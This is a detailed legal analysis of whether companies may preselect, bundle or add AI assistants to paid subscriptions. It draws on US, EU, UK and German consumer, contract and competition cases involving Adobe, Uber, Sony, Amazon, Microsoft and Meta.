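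The government alleged that Adobe had broken all three ROSCA duties. In May 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. Adobe denied wrongdoing but agreed in March 2026 to a settlement worth $150 million, half of it in free services. The government's complaint depended heavily on the fee that customers allegedly did not see, so the case does not establish that preselecting a plan is unlawful in itself.

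The FTC sued Uber in April 2025 over Uber One, its subscription for discounts on rides and deliveries. It alleged that Uber enrolled some people without their consent, exaggerated their savings and charged some of them before their free trial had ended. Uber advertised that members could cancel at any time, but the FTC says cancelling could take up to 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber denies charging people without consent and says most can now cancel in 20 seconds or less. In December 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia joined an amended complaint that also seeks civil penalties. The trial was then due in February 2027. If it goes ahead, the court may have to decide how long a cancellation process can be and still count as "simple".

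### Why there is no federal click-to-cancel rule

The FTC tried to answer that question with a rule. Its existing Negative Option Rule dates from 1973 and covers only plans that announce shipments of goods in advance, so it does not apply to software. In October 2024 the Commission voted 3–2 for a broader version, known as "click-to-cancel", which covered all negative options. Its main requirement was that cancelling be at least as easy as signing up. Rijo reports that the FTC received nearly 70 complaints a day about such subscriptions in 2024, up from 42 a day in 2021.

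Industry groups challenged the rule, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated all of it on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives when a rule would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. It first estimated a smaller effect, but according to Dickinson Wright's *Rule Interrupted*, it skipped the preliminary analysis even after learning that the cost would exceed the threshold. The court held that this harmed the challengers by denying them the chance to comment on the analysis.

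The court did not rule that requiring easy cancellation is beyond the FTC's powers. But Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) notes that the judges criticised the FTC for bringing Section 5's general standards into a narrower rulemaking process. That would have let the FTC seek penalties without first going through the slower procedure that Section 5 requires. A new rule that banned misleading conduct in broad terms might therefore face an objection even if the FTC followed the correct rulemaking procedure.

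In March 2026 the FTC started again with an advance notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), which asks the public whether to amend the 1973 rule. The agency had received more than 100,000 complaints in five years, according to Orrick's *FTC requests feedback on potential amendments to negative option rule* (2026). The comment period closed on 13 April. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) says the FTC could then propose a rule or take no further action. The agency appears not to have proposed one by early December 2026, and ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that any new version will take years.

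In the meantime, the FTC brings individual cases. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comments on Recurring Subscription Rulemaking* counts five new subscription cases and six approved settlements between January 2025 and the notice. A company must therefore infer from other companies' settlements how many cancellation screens are too many.

### California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

California's automatic renewal law is more detailed than ROSCA. Amendments that apply to contracts made, amended or extended since 1 July 2025 require a business to get express affirmative consent to the renewal terms themselves and to keep a record of it. The business must also send a yearly reminder. If it changes the price, it must tell the customer between 7 and 30 days beforehand and explain how to cancel. Customers can generally sue under the state's unfair competition law, which partly makes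 up for the lack of private claims under ROSCA.

For AI upgrades, the price-change notice is probably the most useful part. A Californian whose subscription rises by $30 because it now includes an assistant should be told shortly before paying. The notice must explain how to cancel, but the law does not expressly require it to mention a cheaper plan without AI. New York City has since adopted its own click-to-cancel rule, which requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

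European authorities challenged Prime's cancellation process before the FTC sued. Consumer groups, including the Norwegian Consumer Council, complained about it in 2021, and the European Commission and national authorities then took it up with Amazon under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That year Amazon relabelled the first button in the process "Continue to Cancel", so that people would not think they had already cancelled. It did not make the same change in the United States until October 2022. In July 2022 the Commission announced that Amazon had agreed to let customers in the EU cancel in two clicks, more than three years before the American settlement. The agreement involved no fine or court ruling.

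The EU still has no single rule on cancelling subscriptions, and national laws vary. According to the European Consumer Centres Network (ECC-Net, 2026), which helps people with cross-border complaints, Germany and France require an online cancel button. French traders must give notice one to three months before a renewal, and Italian law requires a written reminder at least 30 days before. The network says that traders selling across borders often ignore these notice rules.

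EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online contract. In *Sofatutor*, a 2023 case about a learning platform, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a subscription starts with a free trial, this right normally arises only once, at the start of the trial. Customers get another 14 days when the paid plan begins only if the trader had not clearly told them that they would have to pay. Someone who takes a clearly explained 30-day AI trial can therefore lose the right to withdraw before paying anything. ECC-Net still considers the law ambiguous and wants the 14 days to start with the first charge. It also suggests that trials expire unless the customer confirms that they want to pay.

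The UK has chosen something close to the first of those proposals. Under subscription rules due to start in spring 2027, customers will have a new 14-day cooling-off period when a free trial becomes a paid contract, and another when a contract renews for a year or more. Traders will have to send reminders before the trial ends and offer a straightforward way to cancel. Until then, British users who forget to cancel an AI trial must rely mainly on general rules about unfair practices.

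### Applying the law to AI subscriptions

The table applies ROSCA's three duties to four ways of selling an AI assistant.

| Design | Terms before billing details | Express informed consent | Simple way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free AI trial that becomes a paid plan | Good fit: price and date of first charge must come first | Good fit: consent must cover the later charge | Good fit: the user must be able to stop before paying |
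| AI tier preselected at checkout | Fits if the price or renewal terms are unclear or late | Arguable: the user pressed "Pay" but may not have noticed the tier | Poor fit: preselection does not affect leaving |
| Paid upgrade button where users expect "Continue" | Good fit, especially with a stored card | Best fit: the user may not know they are buying | Separate question |
| Plan without AI hidden in the cancellation flow | Poor fit if the terms of the AI plan are complete | Arguable: the user agreed without knowing the alternative | Poor fit if cancelling itself is easy |

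Free trials are the easiest case because Congress had them in mind when it wrote the *Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act*. The Act's findings describe sellers who exploited people's expectation that they could accept or reject an offer when the trial ended. Congress still allowed trials to turn into paid plans, so a company that states the price and date clearly, obtains consent and makes cancelling easy will comply. Card networks add their own rules. Rijo notes that since 2020 Visa has required merchants to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a trial. A company that takes no card details at the start avoids most of the problem because it has to ask for payment later.

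A preselected AI tier is harder to challenge. If the screen shows a $10 plan beside a $15 plan with AI, and the $15 plan is already selected, a buyer who presses "Pay $15 a month" has taken a positive step after seeing the price. A regulator would have a better case if the total were in small print or appeared only after the buyer entered a card number. EU law is stricter about additional charges. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader that adds an optional extra by default, without the buyer's express consent, must refund the payment. This clearly covers a preticked "Add AI for €5" box, but a company might argue that a more expensive plan with AI is the main product rather than an extra.

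The misplaced upgrade button most closely resembles Amazon's and Epic's screens. Suppose someone finishes editing a document and a button reading "Finish with AI" appears where "Save" normally is. Pressing it starts a monthly plan on a stored card. The user meant to save a file, and the word "Finish" gives no warning of a charge. Even so, the Amazon ruling suggests that a regulator would need more than a screenshot to be confident of winning on consent. Surveys, complaints, internal messages and records showing that many buyers never used the assistant would help. If the company showed the terms only after taking the card details, the regulator would have a simpler case under the timing rule.

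Hiding the plan without AI is the design closest to the Copilot cases, and ROSCA covers it least well, because the company may have disclosed every term of the plan it sold. A regulator could argue that customers who didn't know about the alternative hadn't given informed consent. But the statute requires disclosure of the terms of "the transaction", and the existence of another plan is not obviously one of those terms. Deception is the more natural theory, as it is in Australia.

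Rules on easy cancellation could make a plan without AI harder to find. In the Amazon case, the page that offered other payment plans counted as a possible obstacle for people who wanted to leave, and Amazon removed it from the American cancellation process in March 2023. Microsoft revealed its Classic plan, which has no AI, at a similar point. If companies shorten cancellation by removing such offers, customers who would have stayed on a plan without AI may never learn that one exists. California's sensible compromise is to allow the offer as long as a cancel button stays visible beside it. Showing the plan before anyone tries to cancel would be better still.

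There appears to be no ruling yet against a seller of a general-purpose AI assistant over how it enrolled or kept subscribers. The nearest American case may be that of Cleo AI, a personal finance app with a chatbot. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $17 million to settle FTC allegations that it had misled people about cash advances and stopped customers who still owed money from cancelling their subscriptions. DoNotPay, which sold a subscription to a "robot lawyer", also settled with the FTC, but that case was about exaggerated claims for the product.

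JustAnswer, a website where people pay for answers from human experts, sells something closer to a typical AI subscription. The FTC alleged in January 2026 that the company advertised access for between $1 and $5 and then charged up to $125 a month. According to Rijo, the FTC says JustAnswer put the subscription fee in smaller type between the card fields and the confirmation button.

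## Is it unlawful to offer a product only with AI included?

It is generally lawful to offer a product only with AI included, provided the seller is open about what the package contains and costs. Consumer law rarely requires a business to sell the parts of a product separately, so a business can usually offer a photo editor only with an AI assistant included. But a company with market power may also have to comply with competition law, which can require more than openness.

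The limits are clearest in the EU, where the Court of Justice (CJEU) has issued four relevant rulings on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. They concern breakdown cover, a laptop, SIM cards and loan insurance. In each case the Court interpreted the Directive, and a national court then had to apply that interpretation to the facts.

### Fuel with free breakdown cover

In January 2007 Total Belgium, which runs filling stations, started giving members of its loyalty club three weeks of free breakdown cover whenever they bought at least 25 litres of fuel for a car. VTB, a company that sold breakdown services, sued to stop the offer. Belgian law at the time banned almost every offer that made one product, even a free one, conditional on buying another. The exceptions were narrow and precise. For instance, a trader could give away an object printed with advertising if it cost the trader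 no more than 5% of the price of the main product.

In *VTB-VAB v Total Belgium* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive ruled out Belgium's ban on combined offers. Combined offers are a way of promoting and selling products, so they are commercial practices and the Directive applies to them. The Directive fully harmonises the rules, so member states may not adopt stricter ones, even to protect consumers better. Only the practices on its blacklist are unfair in all circumstances, and combined offers are not on the list. A court must therefore examine each offer under the tests for misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices. Belgium's ban had exceptions, but it was still incompatible with the Directive because a fixed list of exceptions cannot replace an examination of the facts of each case.

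A member state would therefore struggle to use its own law on unfair practices to require every software company to sell a version without AI. It has more freedom over financial services, where the Directive lets national law go further. For other products, the EU would have to change the rules.

Businesses, not consumers, objected to these offers. VTB sold breakdown cover, which Total was giving away, and the claimant in a joined case was a lingerie shop that objected to a magazine's discount vouchers for lingerie. Drivers who got free breakdown cover had little to complain about. Harm to competitors is mainly a matter for competition law, and the Court's ruling made it harder to pursue under consumer protection law.

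### A laptop sold only with Windows

Vincent Deroo-Blanquart had a stronger complaint as a consumer, because he was paying for something he did not want. In December 2008 he bought a Sony laptop in France for €549. It came with Windows Vista and other programs. When he first used it, he refused to accept the Windows licence and asked Sony to refund the price of the software. Sony replied that the computer and its software were a single offer. It later proposed to take the laptop back and refund the whole price, but he declined and sued, claiming €450 for the software and €2,500 in damages.

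He lost twice before the case reached France's Court of Cassation, which asked the CJEU whether it was unfair to sell a model of computer only with pre-installed software. The CJEU held that this is not unfair in itself (*The sale of a computer equipped with pre-installed software*, 2016). It is unfair only if the seller falls short of professional diligence and also materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour.

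On diligence, the Court pointed to three facts that favoured Sony:

- Many consumers preferred a computer they could use immediately to buying the computer and software separately.
- The retailer had told Deroo-Blanquart before he bought the laptop that it included software, and what each program was.
- Sony had offered to cancel the sale when he refused the licence.

On distortion, the Court stressed that he knew this model was not available without software. He was therefore free, in principle, to choose a comparable computer from another brand, sold without software or with different software. The Court left the French court to decide whether his ability to make an informed decision was nonetheless impaired.

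Sony also did not have to say how much of the €549 was for software. Under the Directive, a buyer needs to know the total price, but not necessarily the price of each component. The CJEU's judgment in *Vincent Deroo-Blanquart contre Sony Europe Limited* (2016) links this conclusion to Sony selling the laptop only with the software. A separate price is less useful to a buyer who cannot buy the laptop alone.

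The free-software group April criticised the ruling in *The CJEU Gives Its Blessing to Racketware* (2016), calling the practice forced bundled selling. The weak point in the Court's reasoning is the phrase "in principle". A shopper in 2008 who wanted a laptop without Windows could not count on finding a similar one in an ordinary shop. The Court did not say what should happen if every comparable product came with the same extra. A claimant could argue that the freedom to choose another brand is then worthless, but that argument would probably fail unless the seller had also fallen short in some other way. The Directive defines distortion as impairing an *informed* decision, and someone who knows there is no alternative is still informed.

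### SIM cards with paid services already switched on

In the third case, the Italian Competition Authority fined two phone companies in March 2012, Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000. The companies sold SIM cards with internet access and voicemail already active, and charged for using these services unless the customer asked to have them turned off. According to the Authority, customers did not know about the services or what they cost. Some phones went online automatically through apps that were always connected, and ran up charges without the owner noticing.

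In *Wind Tre* (2018), the CJEU found that this conduct could be inertia selling, the blacklisted practice of demanding payment for products the consumer did not ask for. Everyone agreed that the companies had supplied the services and charged for them, so the only issue was whether customers had asked for them. The Court reasoned that a customer asks for a service only by making a free choice, which requires clear and adequate information, including the price. If the buyers knew neither that the services were active nor what they cost, they had not chosen them.

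The Court rejected two defences open to the companies. The first was that customers had to do something to use voicemail, such as dialling a number. The Court said this did not show a free choice if they did not know the cost. The second was that customers could have switched the services off. People are unlikely to disable something they have not heard of, at least before the first bill arrives, and the Court doubted that the average buyer had the technical skill to do it.

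Because inertia selling is on the blacklist, the Authority did not have to show that the practice changed anyone's decision. The Italian court still had to check what customers had been told.

### Loans offered together with insurance

The fourth case falls between the laptop and SIM card cases, because the extra was optional but looked compulsory. Between 2015 and 2018, the Italian bank Compass Banca offered customers insurance when they took out a personal loan. Some of the risks it covered had nothing to do with the loan. Customers could have the loan without the insurance, but they signed both contracts at the same time, and the Italian Competition Authority believed many saw them as a single package. Compass said it had explained that the insurance was separate.

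The Authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. Compass refused, saying that its competitors did not have to provide one, and offered instead to ask customers after seven days whether they wanted to keep the policy. The Authority rejected this offer and in November 2019 fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*).

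The Italian court hearing the bank's appeal asked whether the average consumer was a perfectly rational person or someone whose decisions depend partly on how a seller presents an offer (framing). The CJEU (2024) kept its usual definition but accepted that cognitive biases can affect even the average consumer. A regulator must still prove that the practice would substantially alter the average consumer's behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently.

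The Court then held that presenting the two offers together was not aggressive in itself. Undue influence requires pressure, and a confusing presentation is not pressure, even if it makes an option look compulsory. But the practice could still be misleading, because the Directive bans deceiving people about whether they need a service. A trader who offers two separate products side by side may have to explain that the customer can take one without the other.

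The Court also allowed the seven-day gap as a remedy, with conditions. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the judgment, explains that an authority cannot impose such a gap on traders in general as a precaution, but can order one after finding that a particular trader acted unfairly, if nothing less restrictive would work as well.

The same Authority is now investigating whether Microsoft used an aggressive practice when it moved customers to a more expensive plan with Copilot. After the *Compass Banca* ruling, it will need evidence of pressure as well as of confusing messages to prove this. It also suspects that Microsoft misled customers, which it could prove without evidence of pressure.

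### Where an AI assistant falls

Suppose a company sells a photo editor for €12 a month, and only with an AI assistant included. The sales page describes the assistant, gives the full price and says there is no version without AI. This resembles the Sony laptop, and the company would probably win a legal challenge. It would not have to say how much of the €12 pays for the AI. A buyer who dislikes the assistant can choose another editor or go without.

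The comparison with the laptop is imperfect, however, because most people cannot use a computer without an operating system but can crop a photo without an assistant. The Court relied on a market analysis showing that many consumers wanted a ready-to-use computer, so a company selling the editor should have some evidence that many of its customers want the assistant. Records showing that few of them open it would weaken the company's case. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the bundling distorts consumers' decisions, which is difficult when the sales page is clear.

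Suppose the €12 covers 50 AI edits a month, and the program charges €0.20 for each further one. If the company did not make this clear before the sale, the case looks like *Wind Tre*. It would not help the company much to argue that the customer pressed the edit button or could have disabled paid edits in the settings. The analogy is strongest if the assistant works in the background, for instance by automatically retouching every photo the customer uploads. A company that clearly states the allowance and the charge before the sale, and gets the buyer's agreement to them, has a good defence.

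A third company sells the editor for €9 and the assistant for another €3, but designs the checkout so that the two appear inseparable. The closest precedent is *Compass Banca*. The design is probably misleading if it makes the average buyer think the assistant is required. It is not aggressive unless the company adds pressure, for example by warning customers that they could lose their photos if they refuse the assistant.

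The first company offers less choice than the third but faces less legal risk, because it has only one product to describe. The third must make sure that buyers understand both options. The ACCC's case over Microsoft's Classic plan, which had no AI, rests on a similar difference. Someone who wants an editor without an assistant is still better off with the third company, if they notice that they can refuse the assistant.

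The result should be much the same in Britain, whose law derives from the Directive. *Compass Banca*, which the CJEU decided after the UK left the EU, does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

### Avoiding the harm under American law

An openly described bundle is hard to challenge as deceptive in the United States, so a complaint would have to rely on unfairness. The injury may well be substantial enough. If the assistant adds $3 to a monthly price and a million customers do not want it, together they pay an extra $36 million a year.

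But the injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and a new customer can avoid the charge by not buying the editor. The FTC's case against Epic concerned charges that players did not expect, whereas a person who reads "$12 a month, AI included" and clicks "Buy" expects the charge.

The FTC could argue that customers cannot reasonably avoid a product when it has no practical substitute. A student whose university accepts only one file format, or a freelancer whose clients all use the same program, cannot easily choose another product. But this argument would greatly expand the unfairness test, since most products from a dominant company are hard to avoid to some degree. It would also require the FTC to decide whether a feature that many customers use is worth its price to everyone else. American courts have usually addressed a lack of substitutes through competition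 law, where they can examine market power directly.

### Why companies bundle, and who gains

Selling only one version, with AI included, has advantages. The company has a single product to test, secure and support, and its designers can assume every user has the assistant when they build features. Customers have fewer plans to compare. Some people also discover a useful tool they would never have bought separately, because it is hard to judge an assistant's value before trying it. A free trial could also introduce people to the assistant, but many would not bother to start one.

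Bundling can also raise revenue when customers value the parts differently. The economist George Stigler used this idea in the 1960s to explain why film distributors sold films in blocks. Suppose an extra copy costs the seller nothing, and there are two customers:

| | Value of editor | Value of assistant | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | €10 | €2 | €12 |
| Customer B | €6 | €6 | €12 |

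If the company must set one price for each product, it earns the most, €18, by charging €6 for the editor, which both customers buy, and €6 for the assistant, which only B buys. If it sells only the bundle, it can charge each customer €12 and earn €24. Customer A then also gets the assistant, so the two customers together receive products worth €24 to them instead of €22. This is the efficiency argument for bundling, and it is correct in this example.

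But A is worse off. A used to pay €6 for an editor worth €10 and now pays €12 for a package worth exactly €12. The company gains €6, of which €4 is the surplus A has lost and only €2 is the value the assistant adds for A. Somebody who valued the editor at €10 and the assistant at nothing would not buy the bundle. Whether bundling helps customers overall depends on how many people are like each of these three, and a company's enthusiasm for the bundle is weak evidence that it does.

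AI assistants also differ from films and ordinary software because each request uses computing power that the company must pay for. Customers who never open the assistant add almost nothing to that cost but pay the same price, so they help pay for heavy users. This pricing is common and lawful, as with gym memberships, but it gives the company a reason to include people who have no interest in the assistant.

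The savings from offering only one version can also be exaggerated. Microsoft kept its Classic plan alongside the Copilot version, at least for existing customers, so maintaining both was evidently possible. Maintaining two versions would cost more when the AI is part of the product's basic design. A search engine that relies on a language model to interpret every query cannot remove it as easily as an office suite can hide a button.

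### What changes when the seller has market power

Competition law does not normally stop a small company from selling a bundle, because customers and rivals can go elsewhere. The concern is that a company with a strong position in one market will use it to gain an advantage in another. Under the EU courts' approach in an earlier Microsoft case, tying is an abuse if four conditions hold. The company must be dominant in the market for the first product, the two products must be distinct, customers must be unable to get the first without the second, and the arrangement must restrict competition. The company can still try to justify the arrangement by proving that it has benefits.

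Including an AI assistant in a product can restrict competition even if nobody pays extra for it. Once every user of an office suite has an assistant, a rival must persuade people to find, install and perhaps pay for a second. The rival may fail even if its assistant gives better answers, because the first one is already built into the suite. With fewer users, the rival may also learn less about what people want.

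Whether an assistant is a separate product can be disputed. Many people use standalone chatbots, which suggests separate demand for them. A company will reply that an assistant built into a spreadsheet just makes it a better spreadsheet. A US federal appeals court took this kind of argument seriously in 2001, when it refused to treat Microsoft's bundling of a web browser with Windows as automatically unlawful and said that a court should weigh the harm against the benefits of integration.

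### Microsoft Teams and Meta AI

The most useful recent precedent for office software concerns Microsoft Teams, a program for workplace chat and video calls. Slack, a rival, complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft had tied Teams to its office suites for businesses. In June 2024 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Microsoft had done so since at least April 2019, and that it had given Teams an advantage by not letting customers choose whether to have it.

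Microsoft settled in September 2025 by making binding commitments, so the Commission never decided whether Microsoft had broken the law. Microsoft must offer suites without Teams at a lower price and let existing customers switch to them. It must also help rival programs work with its own and let customers take their data out of Teams. Most of these commitments last seven years, but those on compatibility and data last ten.

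Applying the same approach to Copilot would let a business buy the suite without the assistant and spend the saving elsewhere. The lower price is essential. In the earlier Microsoft case, the Commission ordered the company in 2004 to sell a version of Windows without its media player, but Microsoft charged the same for both versions and hardly anyone bought the one without the player.

The cases about Meta AI, the assistant that Meta added to its messaging app WhatsApp, involve two different legal theories. In July 2025 the Italian Competition Authority began investigating whether Meta had abused a dominant position by building the assistant into the app. It was concerned that Meta was imposing the assistant on WhatsApp's users instead of winning them over, and that they might come to depend on it as its answers became more relevant to them. This theory, known as tying, is the closer of the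 two to the complaints of users who cannot remove Meta AI.

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to bar companies whose main product was an AI chatbot from offering it there. The Italian Authority added this to its case, and in December ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. That month the European Commission also began investigating the terms' effect in the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to order temporary measures too, and in March Meta said it would allow rival chatbots on WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee.

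Access of this kind would let a WhatsApp user send questions to a competing chatbot, but it would leave the Meta AI button in place. Only the first part of the Italian case directly concerns how Meta put its own assistant into the app, and even there the Authority could settle for measures that help rivals, such as giving them equal prominence.

### Platform rules on defaults and uninstalling

Investigations like these take years. The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to be quicker. It imposes standing duties on "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission has designated, so the Commission does not have to prove that a particular bundle harms competition.

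Two of the duties come close to a right to refuse an assistant. A gatekeeper must let people easily uninstall applications from its operating system, except those that are essential to the system or device and that nobody else could supply separately. For example, a separate Copilot app on Windows should be removable. A gatekeeper must also let people easily change default settings that steer them towards its own services. For people who want no assistant at all, the uninstall duty is more useful than anything in the Meta investigations, because they can delete the app without choosing a replacement.

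However, the duty to allow uninstalling applies to applications on an operating system. An assistant inside Word or WhatsApp is a feature of an application, so the duty does not clearly cover it. The Commission designated Windows in 2023 but not Office, and it designated WhatsApp as a messaging service, not an operating system. A company could therefore comply by making its standalone assistant easy to delete while keeping the same assistant in its other programs.

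The Act also requires choice screens, on which people pick a search engine, browser or virtual assistant from a list when they first use the gatekeeper's own. The requirement applies only to services that the Commission has designated, and its first designations included no virtual assistant. If it designates one, the screen would have to show the main competing providers, but the Act does not require an option to choose no assistant at all.

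### More assistants, or the option of having none

Competition authorities look for harm to competition, so their remedies usually try to give rivals a fair chance. This directly helps people who want a different assistant, but rival AI companies aren't competing for people who want no assistant, who may end up with several unwanted assistants instead of one.

Such a person could still gain in two ways. First, the authority could apply the Teams remedy and make the company sell the main product separately. A business that buys the cheaper suite need not replace Teams with anything, although the lower price was meant to help competitors. Second, the person could gain indirectly if switching office suites became easier, because a rival could then attract customers by selling one without AI. Whether any company would do so depends on how many people want such a suite and what they would pay.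 Even in a competitive market, sellers can all offer only products with assistants if each finds bundling profitable.

Britain may soon test this question. In October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, a designation for companies with substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products concerned (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The CMA pointed to barriers to switching and is looking at bundling and the position of Copilot's rivals (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). It may also make it easier for developers to connect their products to Microsoft's (Telecompaper, *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft*).

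The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Designation would not itself ban any bundle. The law allows the CMA to impose requirements that stop a designated company from making customers take its other products, but the CMA would have to consult again first. It could require Microsoft to sell a business suite without Copilot at a lower price, or only to give other assistants the same access to documents and email that Copilot has. An employer that wants no AI in its software would need the first requirement. Households might not benefit from either, because the proposal concerns business software.

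## May a company add AI to a service people already pay for?

A company usually may add AI to an existing paid service if the contract allows the change and customers pay nothing extra before their current term ends. A new customer can refuse the whole package, but a subscriber who has paid in advance has already bought the service, and the seller owes them what it agreed to supply.

Suppose Clara pays €60 on 1 January for a one-year subscription to a note-taking service, which stores her notes and copies them between her devices. On 1 June the seller adds an AI assistant that reads all her notes to answer questions about them. The assistant is free for the rest of the year. In December the seller tells Clara that her subscription will renew at €84, with the assistant included.

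To change the contract, the seller needs either Clara's agreement or a variation clause, which lets it make changes without her agreement. Most online services include one in their contracts. Much of the law in this area limits what a variation clause can say and when a seller can rely on it.

### Adding the assistant in June

In the EU, the main rule is Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). It covers digital services that a company supplies to consumers over a period of time. It does not restrict updates that keep the service as promised, such as security fixes. A change that goes further, as a new assistant does, must meet three conditions:

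1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The seller explains the change clearly and comprehensibly.

Bauermeister (2025) points out in *§ 327r BGB und das AGB-Recht*, a study of the German version, that these conditions apply to improvements as well as losses. So Clara's seller cannot avoid them by calling the assistant a bonus.

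The first condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the reason for the change must already be in the contract. The Directive's preamble gives examples such as adapting to a new technical environment or to a larger number of users. Adding an assistant because rivals have one fits these less well, though a seller could argue that it has to keep up with technology. A free assistant meets the second condition, but if the seller charged an extra €2 a month for it, the change would fail, however useful the assistant was.

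Clara can also leave if the change harms her access to the service or her use of it, unless the harm is only minor. The seller must then tell her reasonably in advance, by email or in another form she can keep, what will change and when, and that she can leave. She can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. She would get a refund for the unused months, about €35 if she left on 1 June.

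The test is objective, so disliking AI would not be enough. Clara would have a good case if the assistant made her notes slow to open or got in the way of ordinary searches. It is less clear whether she could leave merely because software now reads her private notes, since Article 19 refers to access and use but does not mention privacy.

Article 19 gives her no right to leave if the seller lets her keep the service without the change, at no extra cost, and that version still works as promised. A switch would probably be enough if it stopped the assistant from reading her notes, but not if it only hid the assistant's button. Article 19 therefore gives companies a reason to keep a version without AI, but the ACCC's theory in the Microsoft case may give them a reason to withdraw it.

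Bauermeister explains that the change counts as a defect in the product if the seller breaks these rules. Clara can then ask the seller to fix the defect and, if that fails, seek a price reduction or sometimes end the contract. A price reduction may be worth little when the seller has added something free, so getting the old version back is probably her most useful remedy.

The European Union has fully harmonised the rules on changing digital services, so a member state would struggle to use its contract law to require separate consent for every new AI feature.

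### Clauses that allow too much

A seller that follows Article 19's procedure can still lose if the contract term allowing the change is unfair. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including ones that let the seller change a product's characteristics without a valid reason. Member states may protect consumers further. In Germany, a term that lets a company change what it promised is void unless the change is reasonable for the customer.

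OLG München (2024), the higher regional court in Munich, applied this rule to the sports streaming service DAZN in *Unwirksamkeit der AGB eines Sport-Streamingdienstes*. DAZN's terms said that the design and availability of its content could vary over time. DAZN argued that it could not know which broadcasting rights it would hold or which teams would qualify for a tournament. The court accepted that a streaming service needs some flexibility, but it found the clause invalid because DAZN could have changed a package for no reason, as long as it still showed sport. A valid clause has to name specific, weighty reasons, so that customers can roughly predict what might change.

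The court also upheld an order against a clause that let DAZN amend its terms for reasons such as "better functionality" and that treated 14 days' silence as agreement. Clara's seller would be unwise to rely on similar wording. A safer clause would specify what kinds of feature the seller may add, why, and what will stay the same.

### What did the customer buy in the first place?

A customer who objects to a change may first have to show that the contract entitled them to the old version. Two Bavarian courts disagreed about this in cases over adverts on Prime Video, the streaming service included in Amazon Prime. In January 2024 Amazon told German members that films and series would contain some adverts from 5 February, and that they could avoid them by paying an extra €2.99 a month.

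LG München I (2025), a regional court, held in *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung* that Amazon Prime members had bought films without advertising breaks. It relied partly on Amazon's email to members, which described the adverts as a change and gave a price for avoiding them. Amazon therefore needed members' consent to add adverts, and had misled them by implying that it did not. Schmitz-Berndt (2026) reports in *Introduction of advertising on Amazon Prime inadmissible without customer consent* that the court ordered Amazon to send corrections to the customers concerned. The judgment was not final as of July 2026.

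BayObLG (2026), Bavaria's highest state court, reached the opposite conclusion in *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen*, dismissing a class action against Amazon that more than 180,000 people had joined. Amazon promised music without adverts in its terms but made no such promise about films. It had shown films without breaks for years, but the court held that this did not oblige Amazon to continue. Members also had no claim for losing Watch Party, a feature for watching together from different places, because it was not in the terms.

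The BayObLG's reasoning would help Clara's seller. A contract that describes storage and copying but doesn't mention AI does not clearly promise a service without it. Clara would have a stronger case if the seller had advertised that no software would ever analyse her notes.

Neither court assessed the adverts under Article 19. LG München I thought that the German version did not apply because Prime Video was not a continuous supply, and BayObLG decided the case on other grounds. LG München I's view of a monthly subscription is narrow and hard to reconcile with OLG München's ruling that Article 19 and the rules on unfair terms apply side by side. Until a higher court settles the point, a German subscriber cannot be sure that Article 19 covers a service like Clara's.

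### Charging more at renewal

If Clara's contract ends on 31 December, the seller can offer her a new one at €84, and she can decline. If the contract renews automatically, the seller is in a harder position because it wants to treat her silence as agreement to a higher price.

Amazon tried something similar with Prime in Germany. In September 2022 it raised the annual fee from €69 to €89.90, starting with each member's next payment. Its terms allowed it to pass on cost increases caused by events outside its control, and it blamed inflation in its email to members. Members could refuse by cancelling. If they did nothing, Amazon would assume they agreed.

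In October 2025 the higher regional court in Düsseldorf held that Amazon's clause for raising Prime prices was void. Amazon argued that members had accepted the increase by not objecting. The court answered that someone who refuses a change to a contract normally keeps the old contract, whereas these members could only pay more or leave. It also found that Amazon did not need to be able to raise prices without members' consent, since it could end any membership at short notice by email. Finally, it found the clause too opaque, because Amazon had chosen to combine delivery, films, music and photo storage in Prime, and no member could check whether the costs of the service had really gone up.

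The same arguments would apply to many AI bundles. Even a valid clause about outside costs would not cover an assistant the seller chose to add. Under the Düsseldorf court's approach, Clara would keep paying €60 if she ignored the December email, but the seller could then end her subscription. heise online's *Invalid price increase* notes that Amazon could have cancelled the memberships and offered new ones at the higher price.

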